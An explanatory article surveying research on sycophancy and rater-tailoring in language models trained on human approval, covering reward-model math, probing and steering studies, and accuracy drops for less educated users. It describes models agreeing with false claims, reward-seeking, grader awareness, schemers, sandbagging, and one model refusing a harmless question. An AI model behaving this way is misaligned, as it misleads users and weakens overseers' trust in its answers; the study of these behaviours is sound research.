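# How trained language models tailor answers to their evaluators without planning to deceive

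## How training on approval can teach a model about its judges

Rater-tailoring is a systematic change in a language model's answers according to the apparent beliefs, identity or expertise of whoever is judging them. A familiar example is a chatbot that corrects a factual error for one user but not for another who seems attached to the false belief. The behaviour lies between two extremes. At one, training can reinforce tricks that raise scores with any judge, and the model need not represent anything about the judge. At the other, a model could work out what a judge will believe and choose its words to mislead. Judging where a real case falls requires knowing something about how the training works and what might be happening inside the network.

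Here, an evaluator is any person or process that judges an output. A rater is a human evaluator whose judgement or reaction becomes a training signal, including an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up button. A grader is an automated process that scores outputs in training or testing.

### From prompts to scores

A language model turns a prompt into an answer by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that adjusts a system by scoring what it does, such a system is called a policy, meaning a function from situations to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as one action, and one score arrives at the end. The score doesn't show which sentence earned it.

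*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classic method for producing the scores. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the model being trained answered 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without human labels. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this process fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

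A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Its training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two answers to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, a judge prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a one-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula has no term for truth, so if contractors tend to pick a warm answer over an accurate one, the warm answer gets the higher score.

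The policy then produces answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that answers that score above average become more likely for that prompt and the rest become less likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Training strengthens whatever scored well, and the model doesn't need to represent why it scored well.

Developers have since added automated graders, which reward a model when its mathematical answer matches the key or its code passes tests. Lambert traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the open model Tülu 3 in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made the method famous. R1's final training stage combined these checks with reward models of human preference, so the same model may have to satisfy both kinds of judge.

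### How a cue about the judge gets into an answer

Suppose a user writes, "I remember that the Titanic sank in 1913. How long after that did the First World War begin?" The ship sank in April 1912 and the war began in July 1914. A good answer corrects the year and gives the gap as a little over two years, while a worse one accepts the wrong year and gives it as "about a year".

Suppose raters slightly prefer the worse answer, some because they share the user's mistake and others because they don't check and find the correction fussy. The reward model will reproduce that preference, and because it scores the answer together with the prompt, it can confine the preference to prompts like this one. Raters would have no reason to prefer "about a year" if the user hadn't mentioned 1913. A policy that always corrected, or never did, would therefore lose points on some prompts. Since every language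 model reads the prompt, a policy can do well in both situations if its answer depends on whether the user has already committed to a year.

Training operates on text and numbers, and no step refers to a belief or an intention to deceive. People's beliefs affect training because they leave traces in what people write, and those traces correlate with what raters approve. Lambert describes the corresponding flaw in real preference data, which can reinforce agreement with the user when it gives too much weight to supportiveness or confidence and too little to accuracy.

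The person who writes a prompt may not be the person who rates the answer. In OpenAI's 2022 arrangement, most prompts came from customers, while contractors did the rating. A belief stated in a prompt was therefore only indirect evidence about the rater, because it depended on the contractor's willingness to side with the customer or guess what the customer would like. When a company trains on feedback from users themselves, the user is the rater, so a cue about the user is direct evidence about the rater.

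A test file in a coding task or the layout of an exam question also indicates that there is an answer key, and "about a year" scores nothing against one. A model trained on both user approval and answer keys could learn to correct dates in quizzes but leave them unchanged in conversation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) suggests a similar split, in which a model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments.

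### Four explanations for one uncorrected date

If the finished model fails to correct the user, at least four things could be responsible, and the answer alone is often not enough to distinguish them.

Training on approval could teach a model a trick that works on every rater. Lambert gives the example of over-trained models producing long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than plainer ones. For the Titanic question, the model might write that war followed soon afterwards and add two assured paragraphs on the naval arms race. That would please both the user who thinks the ship sank in 1913 and the user who knows it was 1912. The model would have a general tendency towards such answers, but no component that has to differ from one user to the next. The evasion would stay the same if the researcher changed the year in the prompt, so this fault of approval training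 is not rater-tailoring.

A habit triggered by a cue is different, because the answer depends on the prompt. The words "I remember that", followed by a claim, might make the model more likely to repeat the claim as fact. The network would probably contain a fairly short path from features of the wording to features of the answer. The correct year may well be stored elsewhere in the network, where this path bypasses it. Such a habit is narrow. If a user revealed the same mistake indirectly, by calling the sinking a disaster of the last full year of peace, the model might correct it because the trigger is missing.

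The network could also compute something about the user, for instance that they believe the year in question is 1913 or are unlikely to look it up, and later steps could use it to determine the answer. Many cues feed into this internal variable for the rater, so the remark about the last year of peace has the same effect as the plain statement. An implicit evaluator model is information about the evaluator that shapes the output in this way, without any reasoning about deceiving that evaluator. People do something similar when they use simpler words with a child without deciding to.

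A plan to leave the rater with a false belief requires more machinery. The network must represent 1912 as the correct year. It must also forecast what each answer would do to the user: a correction will irritate and cost approval, while "about a year" will leave the user content and still wrong. And the choice must depend on that forecast. Choosing an output because the model predicts that it will produce a false belief or an undeserved score is strategic manipulation. (Whether anything short of this deserves the word "deception" depends on the definition, and definitions differ.)

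One way to test whether a model is planning is to change the rating it should expect. Suppose the prompt adds that the user will see an encyclopaedia entry next to the answer before rating it. Leaving 1913 uncorrected would no longer help the rating, so a planning model should correct the date, while a habit triggered by "I remember that" should still leave it alone. The effect of a rater variable is hard to predict, because the answer would change only if training had happened to connect the variable with announcements of that sort.

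### Two early statements of the extremes

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares the people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no references and must rely on interviews and work trials. Some candidates are saints, who honestly want to help. Others are sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or schemers, who have their own plans and behave well until they get the job. All three types can pass the trial. Cotra argues that people training a model face the same problem because they judge it by its outward behaviour.

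In research on chatbots, sycophancy means endorsing a user's view, work or self-image when accuracy calls for correction, and habit alone can produce it. Cotra uses "sycophant" more narrowly, for a model that pursues approval for its own sake, such as a financial adviser that steers customers into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look so good. Cotra also reports the optimists' reply that models may have no long-term goals, may act largely out of habit, and may not fit the essay's characters, which may all be too human.

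Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* supplied an argument for that side, starting from what reward does in the family of algorithms used in approval training. Reward scales an update to the network, and the update strengthens the computations that led to the reward. If a robot earns reward for putting away trash, training strengthens the routines it used to recognise and grab the trash. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already present and contributed to the result.

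Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects just as much for everything that accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours pursuing red objects just as much as pursuing reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that care chiefly about it. Cotra had used the same comparison to explain how a schemer might acquire its private goal, so the analogy does not settle much between them. Højmark and colleagues take from Turner's argument the point that is useful for understanding rater-tailoring, which is that a model can act in ways that consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward.

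Turner's case was weaker on timing, because Turner assumed that a model would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce early in training. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, raters and chatbots before its approval training begins, and Turner has since accepted that approval training may well reinforce such thoughts. The argument therefore shows that a cued habit is enough to explain an uncorrected date, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

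Later writing keeps Cotra's point that different motives can pass the same test, and adds that habits can pass it too. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes fitness-seekers, which pursue reward or something close to it, from schemers and from "kludges", which are bundles of narrower drives and routines that together earn high reward on the training tasks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists saying sycophantic things to the user as one possible part of a kludge. Kludges do badly in new situations that their routines don't cover, so varied training pushes towards something more general. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and narrow routines are quick to run, both of which favour kludges. Users constantly state mistaken facts in much the same words, so a habit would handle many of these cases.

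### Tools for telling them apart

The easiest test is to vary the prompt and see how the answer changes, which is often enough to reveal a tactic that works on every evaluator. To tell whether the model is following a habit, using an internal representation of the evaluator, or carrying out a plan, researchers usually need evidence about what happens before it answers.

One source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If it contains a remark that the user believes the answer is 1913 and will dislike a correction, that is good evidence that the model took this into account. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that written reasoning often doesn't clearly correspond to the action that follows.

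Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from them. If a probe recovers "this user believes 1913", that shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In this example the prompt contains the digits, and the probe might only be detecting them, so a convincing study would include users who reveal the belief without writing those digits.

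Steering tests whether a model uses its information about a user's beliefs when it answers. The researcher adds a vector to the activations that represents, for example, a user who believes the answer is 1912, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, something in the vector drives the behaviour, though the vector may also carry other things, such as a general readiness to contradict people. Steering alone also can't distinguish a plan from a variable that tracks the user's belief and affects the answer, because a plan would use the same information about the user.

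Anthropic has applied both kinds of tool to its own models, and Højmark and colleagues summarise the results. A monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. With Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The Fable result is the stronger of the two because it shows that the representation influenced what the model did.

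Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes about its grader's preferences and test whether its behaviour changes to match. They use "reward-seeking" to mean how much the behaviour depends on those beliefs. They instil the beliefs through further training, partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Even a strong result of this kind leaves the last of the four explanations open, because a model could give its grader exactly what the grader rewards without misleading anyone. Evidence for a plan to deceive would also have to show that the model's choice depends on predicting that the evaluator will make a mistake.

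## Agreeing with the view a user states

Research on sycophancy began with the simplest way to tell a model what its evaluator believes, which is to write the belief into the prompt. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used a language model to invent people with opinions on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Each person gave a short biography and then asked a multiple-choice question. The researchers could keep the question, swap the biography, and count how often the model picked the answer that person would favour. *When Large Language Models contradict humans* (2023), which drew on the same tests, reports that they covered 17 political topics with 58 identities, 109 philosophical topics with 9, and questions from 32 surveys about language processing with 32 identities. Many of the questions had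 no agreed answer, so a model that changed its answer to suit the biography was inconsistent but could not be called wrong.

Larger models followed the biography more closely. Perez and colleagues found the tendency about equally strong in models that had received no reinforcement learning, and suggested as a reason that internet text contains many conversations between people who already agree. This may not hold for every model, since OpenAI's base models, which have only learned to predict text, sided with the user little more than half the time on the language-processing questions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that agreement rose with size in Google's PaLM models, up to 540 billion parameters, and rose with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. The sycophantic models also endorsed plainly incorrect sums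 when a user had done so, even though they could otherwise identify the sums as wrong. Approval training therefore can't be the only source of the habit, though how much it adds was still an open question.

### What assistants did, and what raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five deployed assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes saying that they really liked or disliked the text. Comments on the same text became more positive or negative to match. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy even when the user added "but I'm really not sure", by up to 27% in Llama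 2, which had the largest drop.

In another of their tests, as in the Titanic question, the user's mistake is only a premise of the request. Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, credited each to the wrong poet, and asked for an analysis. The assistants often accepted the wrong attribution. One discussed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath, though it had correctly named Donne when asked directly.

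To see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers turned to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a regression estimated how much each feature mattered with the others held fixed. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

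A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so being misled by a persuasive argument explains their errors better than a liking for flattery does. The defences also had an advantage, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

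Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grew to 32, the assistant adopted users' suggested answers and repeated their misattributions less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model gave biased feedback and repeated misattributions more often. A theory of how approval training produces sycophancy therefore has to explain why optimising for approval can either increase or reduce it.

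### How reweighting changes the rate of agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) present such a theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the usual training objective, which is to maximize a policy π's average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy π₀. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β shrinks the penalty, so β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base policy.

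At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another brings no net gain. Apart from a constant, the marginal value of an answer y is r(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), and this must come out the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised account, training invents no new answers. It multiplies the probability of each existing one by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

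Now let g be 1 when an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 when it doesn't. The average of g under the new policy is the base policy's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights. If the base policy agrees with probability p, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the same result becomes

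change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the base policy accepts the Titanic user's date of 1913 in 30% of its answers, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting the user earns 0. At β = 1, the weights are about 2.72 for agreement and 1 for correction, so Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7, or about 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 24 percentage points, to 54%. At β = 2, it rises to 76%. If correction earns 1 and agreement earns 0, the same formula gives a decrease in agreement.

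| Pressure β | Agreement if agreeing earns 1 and correcting 0 | Agreement if correcting earns 1 and agreeing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% |

A base policy with a firm answer changes less, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1. One that agreed only 1% of the time would agree just under 3% of the time at β = 1 and 7% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only when β is moderate. At β = 5, the same policy would agree 60% of the time. Because the weights are exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can also raise m₁ above m₀, even if the typical agreeing answer scores worse than the typical correction.

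These formulas have no term for a rater's mind, but they still produce different results for different raters. Suppose the rewards in the table's middle column apply to prompts that begin "I remember that", and those in the last column apply to prompts that end "please check my dates", because raters welcomed corrections when the prompt asked for a check. At β = 2, a single policy would then accept the wrong year from 76% of the users who seem sure of it and from 5% of those who ask for a check. An observer might well say the model is judging which users will tolerate being corrected, although reweighting alone produced the difference.

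The account does not explain how a network stores the difference. The calculation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately, but a real network has to generalise from the prompts it saw. The table is equally consistent with a habit triggered by the wording and with an internal variable for the user's attitude.

### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Any gap in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them must come from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between one answer of each kind matter. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when its average log-odds of winning these comparisons are above zero.

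A learned reward can favour correction on average even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of about +0.41 each, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins 1% of the time, which gives about −4.6. The average is slightly negative, so weak optimisation moves the policy towards correction. Stronger optimisation can move it towards agreement instead, because the nine plausible answers still score higher than the correction.

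Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters lean towards agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, and the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does. They did not test this, but it is relevant to any company that trains on feedback from users, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

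They did test the link between rewards and behaviour. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling then increased agreement on those prompts as N grew and decreased it on the others, as the theory predicts. This would explain mixed results like those with the Claude 2 reward model, since an overall rate combines prompts where agreement rises with prompts where it falls.

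The theory also implies that the gap can be canceled by subtracting just enough reward from agreement with false claims. In the worked example, subtracting 1 brings the rate back to 30%, but not to zero, because the base policy's own agreement remains. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement during training, and a policy trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

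### Preference data in which users are often right

Models may learn to agree with users because raters like agreement, but this explanation leaves out whether the user's claim deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The study used three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the share won by the less agreeable one.

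| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable answer won | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable answer won | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often largest where the user was right. In those cases, raters are right to prefer "yes, that's correct" to a needless quibble. This is consistent with the earlier regression on HH-RLHF, which held truthfulness fixed and also found a small effect, but it changes the likely explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and the model can still learn a broader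 association between agreement and reward. The fault would then lie partly in how the model generalises, and not wholly in the raters.

In the last row of the table, where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and a slight preference for the less agreeable answer in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF hardly differ on valid factual claims. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so we would expect this pattern if people are poor judges of answers that contradict them. It is only suggestive support for the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, because the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and competing models.

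A weak preference may still have a large effect after optimisation. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 35.5 comparisons for every 24.9 it lost, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry model. If agreement again starts at 30%, this gap raises it to 38% at β = 1 and 72% at β = 5. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties and applies an average over all claims to false ones, where the true gap may be larger, smaller or negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the choices without training a model on them, so their figures do not show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

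From a catalogue of 3,602 values, researchers picked 20 that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The request to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used automated graders to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps with each value either emphasised or suppressed. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with emphasis and 36.9% with suppression, and the difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 by the end. Another 20 values, chosen at random, gave differences in both directions, so the result shows that a well-meant rubric can increase inappropriate agreement, but not that rubrics usually do. No human scored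 the answers, so a human rater's taste for flattery can't explain the increase.

### User profiles and long conversations

The largest effect in the Meta study came from the prompt, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited undue agreement, each written for a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on the match between the profile and the message rather than on the presence of any biography.

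Conversation history had mixed effects on agreement. A long exchange about science and coding reduced it slightly, by 1.45 points, while conversations full of personal detail raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different person. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from the personal tone of the conversation rather than from correct information about the user.

The clearest sign that models are sensitive to the evaluator may be how often they agreed inappropriately when given no user profile. The 14 models did so with 34.2% of messages whose writers signalled little openness to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those whose writers seemed very open to it. In the preference data, raters also favoured validation more strongly in low-openness conversations. Selection would produce this pattern if resistance to correction were a cue that agreement would be rewarded.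 However, the researchers had to word the messages differently to convey different degrees of openness, so this isn't a clean experiment.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how real users' conversation histories affect sycophancy. Thirty-eight students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was at fault. Adding a memory profile, a summary extracted from the student's conversations, raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly in GPT 5.1.

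These rises are much bigger than Meta's average, but they don't all reflect knowledge of the user. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may by itself have encouraged agreement. Unrelated synthetic conversations with no user in them raised the agreement rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. In the two models Jain and colleagues checked, agreement was not significantly higher when the model had a more accurate picture of the student's personality.

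The results for political explanations were different. Jain and colleagues asked each student how closely an explanation reflected their own views, and compared versions written with and without the conversation history. Including the history made no significant difference by itself. Explanations moved towards a student's politics only where the model could infer those politics from the conversation, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is closer to an implicit model of the evaluator than anything in the stated-opinion tests, because the user need not state the relevant belief explicitly. But the students also judged how well the model had guessed their politics, so part of the link could come from generous students rating both the guess and the explanation highly.

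### Whether the right answer survives inside the model

When a model agrees with a false claim, it may no longer represent the correct answer, or it may still represent it but give the false one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for where in the network the user's opinion begins to determine the answer. The study gave seven models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. When "I believe the right answer is" and a wrong letter came before the question, the models chose that letter 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Part of this may be mere repetition, because two of the models, OPT and Pythia, had received no approval training, and repeating something that has just appeared often helps a model predict text.

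Wang and colleagues also varied who was speaking. Within any one model, agreement changed by at most 4.4% depending on whether the user claimed to be a novice, a competent practitioner or an authority in the subject. Opinions introduced with "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than the same opinions attributed to a third party. A model that forecasts a rater's reaction should respond to expertise, since an expert is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Responding more to "I" than to expertise looks much more like a habit tied to wording than a forecast of the rater's reaction.

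The paper also concludes that the models do not encode the user's expertise at all, because their activations for the three levels overlap in one late layer (one of the network's successive stages of computation). This conclusion is too strong, because the plot also included prompts with no description of the user, and the contrast with those prompts could easily hide finer differences between a novice and a professor. A probe trained to tell the levels apart would have been a fairer test, and other work has found internal representations of who the user is.

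The researchers tracked the answer through the network with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, no option led in the early layers. Without an opinion in the prompt, the correct answer pulled ahead in the later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer took the lead at around layer 19. Calling the correct answer "overridden" is slightly misleading here, because it never built up a strong lead.

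Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between runs. Inserting activations from a neutral prompt reduced agreement in Llama by 36%, and the reverse swap made the model agree 47% of the time with an opinion that was not in its prompt. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, by which point the choice has largely been made. The experiment therefore confirms that late activations determine the answer but does not show how the opinion came to dominate them.

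The logit lens can also miss information that the network holds in a form that doesn't resemble an answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for such information in attention heads, the small components that move information between positions in the text. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the heads that responded most strongly to a false statement on its own overlapped with those that responded most strongly when a user asserted something false, with a median overlap of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated facts stayed at about 70%. The shared heads seem to carry a warning signal that normally reduces this agreement. The accuracy check is less informative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after silencing, no better than guessing on a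 true-or-false task.

The shared heads also remained after Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 with new post-training, even though sycophancy fell about tenfold. Pandey takes this to mean that the models register the error and agree anyway. In the Titanic example, some trace of "1913 is wrong" would be present while the model writes "about a year". A plan to deceive would also require a forecast of the user's reaction, which Pandey's experiments did not look for. Pandey calls some of these heads a "lying" circuit, but explicitly uses the word to mean a measurable difference between true and false assertions, not intent.

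*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's agreement with users who were right to its agreement with users who were wrong. The researchers used only simple sums and facts that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. A user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, or correctly that it is 6, and the model could agree with either claim by repeating the number. For each kind of agreement, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations when it was absent from the average when it was present, and treated the difference as a direction in the network's activation space.

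In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for deserved and undeserved agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The model begins with something like a general signal for agreement and later separates the two cases, although its output looks the same in both. Some of the separation may reflect only whether the claim is true, since the researchers defined the two cases that way.

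Steering showed that the directions affect behaviour. Adding the vector for undeserved agreement changed the rate of undeserved agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest side effect on deserved agreement or praise averaged about 1 point. A single tendency to please would have moved all three behaviours together. Flattery had its own direction throughout the network. The separation was less sharp on harder questions about popular myths, but still present. A model trained to stop endorsing false sums may therefore continue to flatter the user.

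Models may differ in whether they represent different kinds of agreement separately. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way to a user on a fact with adopting a user's opinion after first staying neutral. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two behaviours were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either vector changed both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. A probe trained on Llama's factual cases scored 0.91 at recognising new factual cases but only 0.61 at recognising opinion cases, where 0.5 is chance. Steering Llama with two separate vectors cut its rate of adopting opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

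## Answers that change with who the user seems to be

A user who states no opinion still reveals something through spelling, vocabulary, a first name or a job mentioned in passing. In their 2022 study of agreement with stated opinions, Perez and colleagues also described some users as very educated and others as very uneducated, then asked the models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed uneducated. The researchers called this "sandbagging", a word that usually implies holding back on purpose, but worse answers alone don't show that the models did this.

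### Biographies and wrong answers

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested publicly available models and included a baseline with no description of the user, both of which the 2022 study lacked. The researchers put a short biography before each multiple-choice question, using 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. One invented user was a Harvard neuroscientist. Another was Alexei, who had little schooling, lived in a small Russian village and wrote halting English. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all scored significantly lower for less educated users, and for non-native speakers, than with no biography.

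Alexei differs from the neuroscientist in much more than education, since he also fishes and mends old cars. The researchers therefore wrote matched pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
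| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 shows no reliable difference. Llama does badly with any biography. It scores 11 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but 7 points higher for the less educated American, so the extra text probably disrupts its answers regardless of the schooling described. Only Claude does clearly worse for the less educated user in both pairs, by 2.4 points for the American and 25.5 for the Iranian.

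Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that approval training is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm their existing beliefs, and a model could learn to give such answers to users who seem uninformed. If this were the main cause, accuracy should fall most on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular beliefs. But for the less educated Iranian user, Claude's accuracy fell by 12 points on TruthfulQA and by 26 on SciQ, which mostly tests textbook facts.

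Claude's refusals suggest other causes. The scoring counted refusals as incorrect, and Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, versus 3.6% with no biography. With no biography, it correctly said that nuclear bombs release more of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When the less educated Russian user asked the same question, it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead, which looks like a safety habit triggered by mistake.

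In other replies Claude seemed to take on the user's character. One prompt opened in the voice of a villager and asked how to beat inflation. Claude answered in broken English that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The model seems to have continued in the villager's voice and imitated the villager's ignorance. Text prediction could produce this even if the model had no representation of what the villager would approve of.

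### Real conversations and less fluent prompts

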